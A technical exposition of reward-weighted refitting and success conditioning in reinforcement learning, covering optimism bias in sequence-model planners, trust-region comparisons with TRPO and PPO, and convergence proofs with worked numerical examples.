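A planner that predicts outcomes from successful trajectories alone makes the error that refitting avoids. In the gamble task, it predicts a 100% chance of success for both actions. Nothing in this prediction favors the safe action, so a small advantage of the gamble, such as a shorter run, would lead the planner to gamble. Refitting uses the same 30 successful runs but counts how often each action occurs, and the safe action occurs five times as often as the gamble.

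*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a task of five states. A risky action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, averaging 0, and a safe action gives 6 or 4, averaging 5. Trajectory Transformer, which trains one model to predict states, actions and rewards together, searches for the predicted continuation with the highest return. It finds the one with a reward of 10, so it chooses the risky action. Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from a target return, makes the same choice if the target is 10, because only the risky action produced that return.

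Refitting can use the same data without this error. Adding 10 to every return makes the weights non-negative. The average weight is then 10 for the risky action and 15 for the other. From an even split, the risky action's share falls to 40% after one refit, 31% after two and 23% after three. Villaflor and colleagues instead train separate models for the agent's behavior and for the environment. Their planner can then search for behavior that does well even under the worst predicted response. In the five-state task, the worst outcome is −10 for the risky action and 4 for the other, so the planner chooses the other.

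In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) state that a policy that imitates runs with a given outcome will reliably achieve that outcome if and only if selecting runs by the outcome does not change the environment's state probabilities given the earlier actions. Success in the gamble task fails this condition because the gamble's chance of winning is 0.1 in the environment but 1 among the selected runs. Paster and colleagues add that no policy could generate the selected runs in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat them as expert demonstrations.

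The paper's example has three actions, and the data-collecting policy chose each equally often. The first action always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never returns exactly 1. Among the runs with a return of 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. A policy that imitates these runs has an average return of −0.17, and more data from the same data-collecting policy would not improve it.

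Repeated refitting does improve the policy. If the new policy collects fresh runs and imitates those with a return of 1, the losing action's share falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9, and the average return rises from −0.17 to 0.30 and then to 0.61. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) prove a related general result in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*. They show that retraining a sequence model on its own actions improves the return and reduces "incoherence", their term for a structural flaw in policies that come from simply conditioning the model on a goal.

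When fresh runs are unavailable, Paster and colleagues remove the luck from the fixed dataset instead. Their method, ESPER, trains a neural network to group recorded runs so that knowing a run's group gives no information about chance outcomes. It then labels each run with its group's average return and trains a policy to predict actions from these labels. In the three-action task, a group could contain all the runs that took the same action, and its average return would then be that action's expected return.

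Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning on three tasks, each with a maximum expected return of 1. ESPER scored 1.0 against −0.02 on the gambling task, 0.99 against 0.80 in Connect Four with a randomized opponent, and 0.81 against 0.57 in the game 2048. These figures average only three training runs, but the gap on the gambling task is what the calculation predicts. The comparison shows that optimism lowers returns in trained systems, and that averaging over chance outcomes removes much of the loss. Repeated refitting also averages over chance outcomes, but it needs new runs to do so. Another remedy is to restrict the auxiliary distribution to the true dynamics. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) prove in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* that repeating this kind of fit never raises the expected cost.

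### Fresh samples and the expected weight

The argument depends on fresh runs in the real environment. If the agent filters the original 100 runs again after the first refit, it finds the same 5 gambles and 25 safe actions, so the gamble's share stays at 1/6. Old runs can replace new ones only if the agent corrects for the change of policy.

A simulator can replace the environment only to the extent that its transition probabilities are accurate. In a simulator built from the successful runs alone, both actions always succeed, so further refits leave the gamble's share at 1/6. The simulated success rate is 100%, while the true rate is 43%. A simulator in which the gamble wins 60% of the time would be worse, since each refit would multiply the odds of gambling by 1.2. The policy would eventually gamble almost always and succeed 10% of the time in the real environment.

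The chance events must also be new in each round. If a game deals the same cards in the same order every round, a policy can learn actions that work only for that order. The environment is then effectively deterministic during training, and refitting correctly finds the best policy for it, but that policy performs worse when the order changes.

Even with fresh samples, the argument shows only that the loop increases the expected weight. This is the same as increasing the expected return only if the weight is proportional to the return. In the five-state task, suppose the filter keeps only runs with a return of 10. After one refit, the policy always takes the risky action, which has the highest probability of passing the filter but an average return of 0 instead of 5. Fresh runs don't correct this, because the risky action does pass the filter more often. Exponential weights can also bring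 back risk-seeking.

A policy that maximizes expected return can still gamble. If a win by gambling gives a reward of 6 and a success with the safe action gives 1, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. Repeated refitting then leads to a policy that almost always gambles and loses nine times out of ten. This policy has the highest average reward, and it isn't optimistic, because the weights reflect how rarely the gamble wins. A user who wants fewer losses has to choose a different weight.

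## How much a single refit improves the policy

A refit never lowers the expected return if the averages are exact and the weight is proportional to the return. For a policy stored as a table, with a separate probability for each action in each state, one can also calculate the gain. It depends on how much the action values differ among the actions the policy already takes.

### The exact update and its gain

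With the reward still to come as the weight, the fit in each state looks for the candidate policy π′ that maximizes

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) log π′(a|s).

The factors π(a|s) Q(s,a) add up to V(s). If V(s) is positive, dividing by it turns them into a probability distribution f(a). For any candidate, Σ f(a) log π′(a|s) falls short of Σ f(a) log f(a) by exactly KL(f‖π′), which is zero only when π′ equals f. The best fit is therefore the update already given for a policy stored as a table:

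π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s).

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* proves the same formula for continuous actions, with densities in place of probabilities. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) [1 + A(s,a)/V(s)].

An action that is 10% better than average becomes 10% more probable.

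Suppose that the agent uses the new policy for one action in state s and then goes back to the old one. Its expected return is Σ π_new(a|s) Q(s,a), which equals the average of Q² over the old policy's actions, divided by V(s). Since V(s) is the average of Q, the gain over the old policy is

(E[Q²] − E[Q]²) / V(s) = Var(Q) / V(s).

A variance cannot be negative, so this one-step change never lowers the expected return. Also using the new policy for the second action adds another non-negative gain in whatever state the agent has reached, and the same holds for every later action. The value of the new policy in state s is therefore at least V(s) + Var(Q)/V(s). This is stronger than the EM guarantee, which covers only the average return over the starting states.

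In the two-action example, the variance is 0.09 and the gain is 0.09/0.6 = 0.15, which matches the earlier rise from 60% to 75%. Dayan and Hinton observed that adding a constant to every return slows the loop. The constant raises V(s) but leaves the variance unchanged, so the gain shrinks.

### Action-influence and the size of the policy change

Dividing the one-step gain by V(s) gives the relative gain, Var(Q)/V(s)², which Russo calls the action-influence of the state, I(s). It is the square of the ratio of Q's standard deviation to its mean. It measures how strongly the policy's random choice of action affects the chance of success, and it is zero if the policy always takes the same action or if all the actions it takes succeed equally often.

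The χ² divergence measures how far a candidate policy has moved from the old one:

χ²(π′‖π) = Σₐ π(a|s) [π′(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1]².

Russo proves that for an exact refit, three quantities are equal in every state: the relative advantage (the new policy's average advantage divided by the state's value V), the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old, and the action-influence. By the update formula, the relative change in an action's probability, π_new/π − 1, is A/V. The χ² divergence is therefore the average of (A/V)² under the old policy, which equals Var(Q)/V² because the advantages average to zero under that policy. The variance calculation above gives the same value for the relative advantage.

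In the two-action example, all three quantities equal 0.25. The success rate rises by a quarter of its old value. Each action's probability changes by half of its old value, and the standard deviation of the success rates, 0.3, is half their mean, so both of these ratios square to 0.5² = 0.25.

Russo's results are for runs that either succeed or fail, but treating the return as a probability of success extends them to returns between 0 and 1.

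### The constrained problem that a refit solves

The gain of any candidate policy over the old one is the sum of its advantages over the states it visits:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s,a),

where d′(s) is the expected number of visits to state s per run of π′. Maximizing this directly is difficult because the visits change with the policy. Trust-region methods replace d′(s) with the old policy's visits d(s), which gives a local estimate U(π′) of the gain. The estimate is reliable only near the old policy, so these methods also limit how far the new policy can move.

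Refitting involves no explicit limit of this kind. Russo nevertheless proves that the exact refit maximizes U(π′) among all policies that satisfy

Σₛ d⁺(s) χ²(π′‖π) ≤ Σₛ d⁺(s) I(s),

where d⁺(s) is the expected number of visits to s in the old policy's successful runs. The right-hand side is the radius of the trust region. The user does not choose it, because the old policy and the environment determine it.

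For the proof, let x = π′/π − 1 be a candidate's relative change in an action's probability, and let y = A/V. Successful runs visit a state in proportion to d(s)V(s), so U(π′)/J(π) is a weighted sum of the products xy. With the same weights, the constraint is that the sum of x² is at most the sum of y². The sum of xy is at most the square root of (sum of x²) × (sum of y²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the constraint limits it to the sum of y². The refit reaches this limit because it sets x equal to y.

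The theorem shows that no other policy within this radius has a higher local gain, but not that the radius is a good one. Refitting is the update π(1 + cA/V) with c = 1, and the same proof applies to any other c that keeps all probabilities non-negative, with a radius c² times as large.

### Why an exact refit can stand still

Russo's example of a weak refit is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the starting policy pulls each half the time. Its success rate is 0.5, so the refitted policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. This raises the success rate to 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. The best policy would reach 0.505, so the refit closes only 1% of the gap.

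The action-influence here is 0.0001. Both arms succeed about equally often, so knowing that a run succeeded provides almost no information about which arm the agent pulled. In *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) derive the relative gain an agent would make if it could reproduce the return-weighted distribution of whole runs, including the luck in them. This gain is the variance of the return divided by the squared mean. In the bandit it equals 1, which would double the success rate to 100%. But the choice of arm accounts for only 0.0001 of the variance in outcomes, and the refit can gain only from that part. In the earlier gamble task, the choice of action accounts for 19% of the variance, so the first refit gains far more.

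A refit also barely improves the policy when the policy hardly varies its actions, even if better ones exist. Suppose a policy chooses between an action that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time, and it picks the better one only 1% of the time. One refit raises the better action's share to 2.9% and the policy's success rate from 30.6% to 31.8%. If the policy never takes the better action, the refit changes nothing. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a bonus for randomness can help by keeping the returns varied.

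In all these cases, the exact update does not make the policy worse. It raises the probability only of actions that are better than the policy's average, and when it weights the actions almost equally, it barely changes the policy.

### Policy change as a diagnostic

Checking whether a refit has helped usually means running the new policy and scoring the results, which can take a lot of resources. Russo points out that the size of the policy change provides an estimate of the improvement without new runs. To compute it, one sums the χ² divergence between the new and old policies over every state visited in a successful run that the fit did not use, then averages over such runs. For an exact refit, this average equals U(π_new)/J(π), the local estimate of the relative gain. The calculation needs both policies' full action probabilities at each state. Using only the recorded actions would bias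 it, because actions in successful runs follow the new policy's distribution, not the old one's.

The local estimate can differ from the true gain when there are several decisions. Suppose action A still succeeds 90% of the time, but action B now leads to a second choice, between an action that succeeds 60% of the time and one that always fails. The starting policy splits evenly at both points and succeeds 60% of the time. The diagnostic predicts a relative gain of 50%, or a success rate of 90%. The actual rate after refitting is 82.5%, because the new policy picks B less often and so benefits less from its improved second choice.

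Sampling noise is a larger problem when the true change is small. In Russo's bandit, 1,000 runs produce about 500 successes, and chance alone creates an average χ² divergence of about 0.002, which is 20 times the true action-influence. A small action-influence also doesn't show that the policy is good, since a poor policy that never varies its actions has a value of zero. The diagnostic is therefore most useful as a warning that a round has achieved little. Russo leaves open how well it works in large-scale training.

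### Comparison with TRPO and PPO

Two widely used methods, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), maximize the local gain U while limiting the policy change. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) prove that the true gain is at least U minus a constant times the largest KL divergence in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so an update that respected this bound would be tiny. TRPO instead caps the average KL(π‖π′) at a radius the user sets.

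Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once this ratio has moved more than about 20% in the favorable direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this clipping as an approximation to a trust region that avoids TRPO's computationally intensive second-order calculations.

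The table shows the probability of the better action after one update from an even split, computed with exact action values. TRPO's trust-region radius is 0.01, and the PPO figure is the probability at which clipping removes the incentive to increase it further.

| Success rates of the two actions | Exact refit | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.505 and 0.495 | 50.5% | 60% | 57% |

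The refit takes a large step when the choice of action matters and a very small one when it does not, whereas the limits in TRPO and PPO do not depend on how much the actions differ. This helps reconcile two opposing descriptions. Russo calls success conditioning cautious. Ghosh and colleagues argue that most TRPO-type methods are too conservative because they penalize any departure from the old policy, whereas the EM bound penalizes departure from the improved one. Either description can be correct, depending on the action-influence.

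The constraints also differ in which changes they discourage. TRPO's KL divergence becomes infinite if the new policy drops an action that the old one took. The χ² divergence allows this but heavily penalizes a shift toward rare actions. For a policy that takes three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, switching to always taking the first action gives a χ² divergence of 1.04, while always taking the third gives 49. If the divergence is limited to 0.1, an action with probability 1 in 10,000 can rise to about 10% under TRPO's constraint but only to 0.3% under the χ² constraint. It can rise to about 2% if the arguments of the KL divergence are reversed, as in some other methods.

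Comparisons at a fixed budget can understate how much refitting changes the policy, because its radius grows with the action-influence. If the rare action always succeeds and all others always fail, the radius is 9,999, and one exact refit moves all the probability to the rare action. The difficulty is then finding the action, since the agent needs about 10,000 runs to see one success.

The guarantees differ too. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that a trust-region step can lower performance by at most an amount that depends on the radius, while an exact refit cannot lower it at all. The exact refit's guarantee does not cover neural networks with estimated advantages, where errors are unavoidable. TRPO and PPO are designed for these conditions, in which limiting the step matters a great deal. In the PPO paper's tests on seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scores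 0 and the best result scores 1, the version without a limit averaged −0.39 and the version with clipping averaged 0.82.

### Whether the safe step is too small

A refit that does no harm may still improve the policy too little to justify new runs. In the bandit, each exact refit multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by about 1.02. By Brun and Sun's formula for repeated refits, the policy needs 110 rounds to pull that arm 90% of the time and 230 rounds to reach 99%. An agent that pulled each arm 20,000 times could expect to see a difference of two standard errors between them, and could then switch completely to the arm that did better.

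The bandit's arms differ by only one percentage point, so choosing the better one matters little there, but small effects add up in long tasks. Suppose a run has 100 steps. At each step, a good action always lets the run continue, and a bad one ends it in failure 2% of the time. A policy that chooses evenly between the two succeeds in 36.6% of runs, while one that always takes the good action never fails. The action-influence at each step is again about 0.0001, so one refit raises the success rate only to 37.0%, and reaching 90% takes more than 140 refits.

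With exact values, the step can safely be larger. The update π(1 + cA/V) has a one-step gain of c Var(Q)/V, which is never negative. In the bandit, c can be as high as 100, which moves all the probability to the better arm at once. But c also multiplies estimation errors. With 1,000 runs, chance typically shifts an arm's share of the successes by about 2 percentage points, four times the true shift of 0.5. Setting c to 100 would then often commit the policy to the wrong arm. A stricter definition of success can also enlarge the step, though it may change what the loop maximizes.

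Another option is to keep the update and change how the policy explores. Russo suggests that grouping actions into chunks may raise the action-influence. In the 100-step task, suppose the starting policy picks one of the two actions at the start and repeats it throughout. The bad action then succeeds in 13% of runs, so a single choice has a large effect. The starting success rate is 57%, and one refit raises it to 90%. The parameter noise in PoWER is a similar change.

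## Where repeated refitting ends and how fast

An exact refit never lowers the value of any state. Because rewards are bounded and discounted, the values are bounded too, so they converge under repeated refitting. This argument does not show that they converge to the best attainable value, because a rising sequence can converge below it.

Repeated refitting could stop improving at many different policies, because an exact refit does not change a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, even if that action is the worst one. General EM theory does not rule this out, since it guarantees only a stationary point. In 2026, Russo still listed the convergence of repeated success conditioning as an open problem and warned that progress could stall if the policy collapses onto a poor choice. A 2021 proof had already covered tasks in which every reward is positive.

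A task with two decisions shows how such a collapse might begin. A short route succeeds 50% of the time. A long route leads to a junction, where a left turn succeeds 90% of the time and a right turn 10%. The best plan is to take the long route and turn left. The starting policy picks each route half the time but turns left at the junction only 10% of the time, so the long route at first succeeds only 18% of the time. The first refit therefore moves probability away from the long route, even though the best plan uses it.

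| Number of refits | Success rate of the long route | Long route's share of choices | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 50% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 26% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 26% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 51% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 97% | 0.89 |

The long route's share falls until the policy has learned to turn left, and then it recovers. With exact averages, the odds of turning left grow ninefold per refit, however rarely the agent reaches the junction. If the starting policy turns left only 0.1% of the time, the long route's share falls to 1.2% and takes 12 refits to return above half. A proof of convergence has to show that the better action always recovers in this way.

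### The 2021 convergence theorem

Štrupl and colleagues supplied such a proof in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. They showed that the values converge to those of an optimal policy under several conditions. The sets of states and actions must be compact (closed and bounded), such as any finite set or the range of torques a robot's motor can produce. Rewards must be positive, the discount factor must be below 1, and rewards and transition probabilities must vary continuously with the state and action. The starting policy must give every action in every state a positive probability (a positive density, if actions are continuous) and vary continuously across actions. Each refit must be exact, with no restriction on the form of the policy.

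Vₙ and Qₙ denote the values of the policy after n refits. Both rise from round to round and stay below the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, so they have limits V_L and Q_L. This does not yet show that any policy has V_L and Q_L as its values.

The proof first shows that the two limits satisfy the usual relation, in which Q_L(s,a) equals R(s,a) plus γ times the average of V_L over the next states. It also shows that the action values converge uniformly: for any chosen margin, there is a round after which all of them lie within that margin of their limits. This step needs compactness, because without it some actions' values could still be far from their limits after any number of rounds.

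The next step is to compare two actions a and b in the same state. Each refit multiplies their odds by the ratio of their current action values, so after n refits

πₙ(a|s) / πₙ(b|s) = [π₀(a|s) / π₀(b|s)] × ∏ Qᵢ(s,a) / Qᵢ(s,b), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

Suppose b is nearly the best action according to Q_L and a is clearly worse. From some round onward, the ratio of a's action value to b's stays below a fixed number α < 1, so each refit multiplies the odds of a against b by at most α. Earlier rounds may have favored a, as they favored the short route in the example. But there are only finitely many such rounds, and each changes the odds by a finite factor, so the later geometric decline outweighs them. The short route's early advantage was a factor of 2.8, and each later refit divides its odds by about 1.8. In the limit, all the probability moves to the actions that are best according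 to Q_L.

It follows that V_L(s), the limit of the policy's average action value, equals the largest Q_L(s,a). Substituting the first relation gives

V_L(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_L(s′) ].

This is Bellman's optimality equation. When the discount factor is below 1, its only solution is the value function of an optimal policy, so V_L must be that function.

The comparison of odds also explains why the loop does not get stuck at inferior policies, even though the update leaves them unchanged. If the policy is close to one that always takes an inferior action, some better action has a higher action value, so its odds grow with each refit. The loop can stay at the inferior policy only if the better action has probability exactly zero, which the condition on the starting policy rules out.

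When actions are continuous, a policy with a density gives every action probability zero in every round, including the best one. The theorem therefore states that the probability of any neighborhood of the best actions tends to 1. If several actions tie for best, the policy may shift probability among them forever, so the theorem treats the tied actions as a single point.

This proof is longer than the usual one for value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best total obtainable from one action followed by the current values. Each sweep of value iteration shrinks the distance between any two sets of values by at least the factor γ, so a sweep can leave only one set of values unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues could not use this argument because refitting leaves many different policies unchanged.

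### Linear and slower convergence

For finite sets of states and actions, Štrupl and colleagues also prove that convergence is at least linear, which means that the gap to the optimal values eventually stays below a sequence that shrinks by a fixed factor per round. The factor is

α = 2λ / (0.9 + 1.1λ).

λ is the largest ratio, across all states, of the best non-optimal action's value to the optimal value. If the only choice is between actions worth 2 and 1, λ is 1/2 and α is about 0.69. The gap in this example halves with each refit once it is small, so the bound is somewhat loose. The example also shows that faster than linear convergence cannot be proved for all finite problems.

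Convergence can be much slower when actions are continuous. Suppose an action can be any number a between 0 and 1 and is worth 1 + a, and the starting policy is uniform. After n refits, the policy's density is proportional to (1 + a)ⁿ, and the gap to the optimal value of 2 is about 2/n. The gap is 0.17 after 10 refits, 0.02 after 100 and 0.002 after 1,000. With only two actions, worth 2 and 1, and an even split at the start, 10 refits reduce the gap to 0.001. Convergence is slower in the continuous problem because some actions are only slightly worse than the best, and refitting shifts probability away from them slowly.

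Štrupl and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a grid of four connected rooms. The agent starts in the upper left corner and must reach the lower right one, moving one square at a time in any of four directions. A move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0.001 for any other step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Across 100 random starting policies, the average value error fell smoothly toward zero and the return rose correspondingly.

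The test used a table for the policy and computed the action values from the known transition probabilities, so it doesn't show how well the loop works with sampled runs. The reward of 0.001 was included because the theorem requires positive rewards. It adds only 0.01 to a discounted return, which is small compared with the reward for reaching the goal. But in squares from which a random policy takes very long to reach the goal, it can make up most of the value at first, making the actions look almost equally good.

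### A shorter proof for finite problems

Brun and Sun give a different proof for finite sets of states and actions. It allows zero rewards, starting policies that never take some actions, and undiscounted tasks, provided that the equations for a policy's values have a unique solution. Requiring a unique solution rules out certain endless loops. For example, if an undiscounted task has a waiting action that earns nothing and returns the agent to the same state, a policy that always waits gives the equation V = V, which any number satisfies.

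The proof starts from a formula for the policy after k refits:

πₖ(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × [Q₀(s,a) Q₁(s,a) … Qₖ₋₁(s,a)] / [V₀(s) V₁(s) … Vₖ₋₁(s)].

Each refit multiplies an action's probability by its action value and divides it by the state value, and the formula collects these factors. Multiplying both sides by Qₖ(s,a) and summing over actions turns the left side into Vₖ(s). Moving the state values to the left then gives

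V₀(s) V₁(s) … Vₖ(s) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) Q₀(s,a) Q₁(s,a) … Qₖ(s,a).

We can check this with the action values 0.9 and 0.3 from the earlier two-action example. The state value is 0.6 at the start and 0.75 after one refit, so their product is 0.45. The right side is the average of 0.9² and 0.3², which is also 0.45.

All the terms of the sum are non-negative, so the product of the state values is at least as large as any one of them. Choose the term for the action a* that has the highest limiting value among the actions the starting policy takes. Taking the root of order k + 1 on both sides turns the products into geometric means:

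geometric mean of the Vⱼ(s) ≥ π₀(a*|s)^(1/(k+1)) × geometric mean of the Qⱼ(s,a*).

As k grows, the root of the starting probability approaches 1, and the geometric means approach the limits of the two sequences. The limiting state value is therefore at least as high as the limiting value of a*. It cannot be higher, because a state value is an average of action values, so the two are equal. Bellman's optimality equation follows as before, except that the maximum covers only the actions that the starting policy takes with positive probability. Brun and Sun reach this conclusion with a slightly longer argument that uses the average ratio of each state value to the best available action value.

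By the inequality, the starting probability of a* matters little in the long run. If it is one in a million, the root is 0.87 after 100 refits and 0.986 after 1,000.

### Counting the refits for a single choice

With only one decision, the action values never change, and the number of refits follows from the odds. Let r₁ and r₂ be the expected rewards of the better and the worse action. Each refit multiplies the odds of the better action by r₁/r₂, so from an even split the number of refits needed to reach given odds is

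k = log(odds) / log(r₁/r₂).

For Russo's two arms, r₁/r₂ is 0.505/0.495, or about 1.0202, and a 99% share means odds of 99 to 1. By the formula, reaching that share from an even split takes log 99 / log 1.0202 = 4.595 / 0.0200 ≈ 229.8 refits, which rounds up to the 230 mentioned earlier. If the policy started with 1% on the better arm, it would need another 230 refits to reach an even split. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, five refits take the policy from an even split to past 99%.

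Brun and Sun prove a general bound for any number of actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Let D be the starting probability of choosing a best action, and E the ratio of the best reward to the second best. The expected reward is within ε of the optimum once the number of refits reaches the smaller of

log[(1 − D)/(Dε)] / log E  and  log(1/D) / ε.

The first expression grows with log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction of the gap takes the same number of refits, about 115 in Russo's bandit. The bound is loose. When the policy picks the better arm 99% of the time, the gap is already down to 0.0001, because the arms differ by only 0.01. The bound guarantees this gap only after 461 refits, because it ignores how little reward a wrong choice loses when the arms are so similar.

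As the two best rewards approach each other, log E goes to zero and the first expression becomes useless. The second does not depend on E, because actions with nearly equal rewards take many refits to separate, but choosing the worse one loses little reward. For any two actions and an even initial split, 70 refits bring the expected reward within 0.01 of the best.

### Longer tasks, value iteration and policy iteration

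In a task with several decisions, the action values change as later choices improve, and early refits can favor the wrong action. The linear rate in the 2021 paper applies only once the action values are close enough to their limits to rank the best actions correctly, and the paper does not bound how long this takes. It happens by the third refit in the two-route task but could take far longer in other tasks.

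Brun and Sun bound the total number of refits from the start for discounted tasks, with rewards scaled so that no optimal value exceeds 1. For discount factors of at least 1/3, every state is within ε of its optimal value after at most

[2 log(1/π_min) / (1 − γ)] × (1/ε)ᵖ refits, where p = 1 + log[4γ / (Φ²(1 − γ))] / log[2/(1 + γ)].

Here π_min is the smallest positive probability that the starting policy gives to any action. Φ is the lowest value, across all states, of the best available action when the starting policy chooses all later actions. The exponent p increases when rewards further in the future count more and when the starting policy collects little reward from some state. π_min matters less because it enters only through its logarithm.

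The proof divides the refits into blocks and treats each block as one approximate step of value iteration. In earlier blocks the policy may have moved toward actions that later turn out to be inferior, and a block has to be long enough to reverse those changes, so each block is several times as long as the one before. The number of blocks grows with log(1/ε), and because their lengths grow geometrically, the total number of refits grows as a power of 1/ε. The same effect appears on a small scale in the two-route task, where the longer the policy takes to learn the left turn, the more refits it needs afterwards to bring the long route back.

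With Φ = 0.5, the exponent p is about 10.6 for a discount factor of 0.5 and about 98 for a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.9, the bound for a gap of 0.1 exceeds 10⁹⁸ refits. Brun and Sun describe their rates as worst-case limits and expect that typical tasks may converge faster. The bound also seems loose. As the discount factor goes to zero, the task becomes a single choice, but the bound approaches order 1/ε instead of the log(1/ε) they prove directly for that case. The result is therefore best read as proof that an explicit limit exists, not as a prediction of how many refits a real task takes.

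Value iteration needs only on the order of log(1/ε) sweeps to come within ε of the optimal value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting error of at most 1, it comes within 0.1 after 22 sweeps. Policy iteration is at least as fast and may need only on the order of log log(1/ε) rounds. For a problem with a single choice, it finishes in one round. Some variants of TRPO have proven rates of order 1/ε².

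Policy iteration is the most direct comparison, because both methods depend on the action values of the current policy. An agent that knows these values exactly has little reason to move toward the greedy policy in small steps, since policy iteration adopts it at once. Refitting is useful when the agent has only its own weighted runs.

### Adding a constant to the rewards

The 2021 theorem requires positive rewards, and EM requires non-negative weights. If some rewards are negative, adding a large enough constant to all of them meets both requirements. For a single choice, this leaves the best action unchanged but slows convergence, because the speed depends on the ratio r₁/r₂, which moves toward 1. The table shows how many refits it takes to raise the better action's probability from 50% to 99%.

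| Constant added | Rewards 0.9 and 0.3 | Rewards 0.505 and 0.495 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 230 |
| 1 | 13 | 690 |
| 10 | 82 | 4,825 |

When a large constant is added to every reward, the number of refits grows roughly in proportion to the constant. The slowdown that Dayan and Hinton noticed also appears in the 2021 proof, where adding a constant moves the factor α closer to 1. In long tasks even a small constant has a large effect, because it accumulates over the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.01 to every reward raises every action value by 1.

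The approximate Newton step that Furmston and Barber derived also explains why adding a positive constant to every reward slows refitting. The step divides the slope of the expected return by a curvature term. The constant leaves the slope unchanged because it raises every policy's expected return equally, but it increases the curvature term. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 and an even split, adding 1 shortens the first step in the log odds from 0.6/0.6 = 1.0 to 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the slope and the curvature term by the same factor, so it does not affect the speed.

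A user who adds a constant should therefore choose the smallest one that makes every reward nonnegative, which requires a good lower bound on the rewards. If the rewards never fall below −1 but the user can only be sure that they stay above −100, the safe constant is a hundred times larger than necessary and the loop is correspondingly slow. In tasks of variable length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can even change which policy is best, because longer runs receive it more times.

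Subtracting a constant speeds up the loop for the same reason, but the weights must stay non-negative. In Russo's bandit, subtracting 0.49 from both success rates would leave 0.015 and 0.005 and cut the number of refits needed from 230 to five. But a single run returns either 0 or 1, so subtracting 0.49 would give a failure a negative weight. The subtraction works only on estimated action values, which the simple loop avoids computing.

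### Actions and states outside the starting policy's reach

In the product formula, the starting probability is a factor of every later probability, so an action that starts with probability zero stays there, however often it would succeed. Suppose three actions succeed 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, and the starting policy chooses only between the first two. The loop converges to the second action and a success rate of 60%. Because it has no data on the third action, it behaves just as it would if 60% were the true optimum.

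An action that starts with a tiny probability can still become the most likely one. If the third action starts at one in a million and the second has almost all the rest, each refit multiplies the third action's odds against the second by 1.5, and it overtakes after 35 refits. This calculation assumes exact averages. An agent that collects 1,000 runs per round would probably never see the action, and one fit to a sample without it can remove it for good.

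States with a value of zero need separate treatment, because the update divides by the state value. The 2021 theorem avoids the problem by requiring positive rewards everywhere. Its appendix only sketches an extension of the proof to zero rewards, where an action's probability can fall to zero and comparing odds may then involve dividing by zero. Russo assumes that every state where the agent still has a choice offers some chance of success, however small. Brun and Sun delete the states whose value is zero under the starting policy and redirect all transitions into them to the absorbing state that ends the run.

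The deletion means that the loop cannot improve the policy in those states, but refitting could not have improved it there anyway. If rewards are never negative and a state has a value of zero, no sequence of actions that the starting policy might take from that state earns any reward. Only an action that the policy never takes could help, and refitting does not introduce new actions. For example, a robot that never closes its gripper gets a value of zero for every position near the object, so weighting its runs by success cannot teach it to grasp. It needs a demonstration, some added randomness in its actions, or a reward for partial progress.

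### Whether slow convergence is worth having

Brun and Sun acknowledge that refitting is slower than other methods, but argue that this can be an advantage. The distribution of actions doesn't change abruptly, and the policy never takes an action that the starting policy would not have taken. The policy also remains random, so the agent's own runs keep providing information about every action it might still need, whereas an agent that switches completely to one action learns nothing more about the others.

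The last advantage weakens as the loop proceeds. After 230 refits, Russo's worse arm still receives 1% of the pulls, but after 460 it receives only 0.01%, and a typical sample would no longer contain it. In the two-route task with a rare left turn, the share of the better route falls to 1.2%. The restriction to the starting policy's actions protects against untested behavior, but it also makes the quality of the final policy depend on the quality of the first.

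Evidence from a related family of methods supports the case for small steps. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares several versions of policy iteration that work with imperfect estimates. Ordinary approximate policy iteration switches completely to the actions that look best, while conservative policy iteration mixes them into the old policy a little at a time. Scherrer shows that the conservative method's performance guarantee can be better by an arbitrarily large factor, but that the number of rounds it needs relative to the ordinary method grows exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the error per round.

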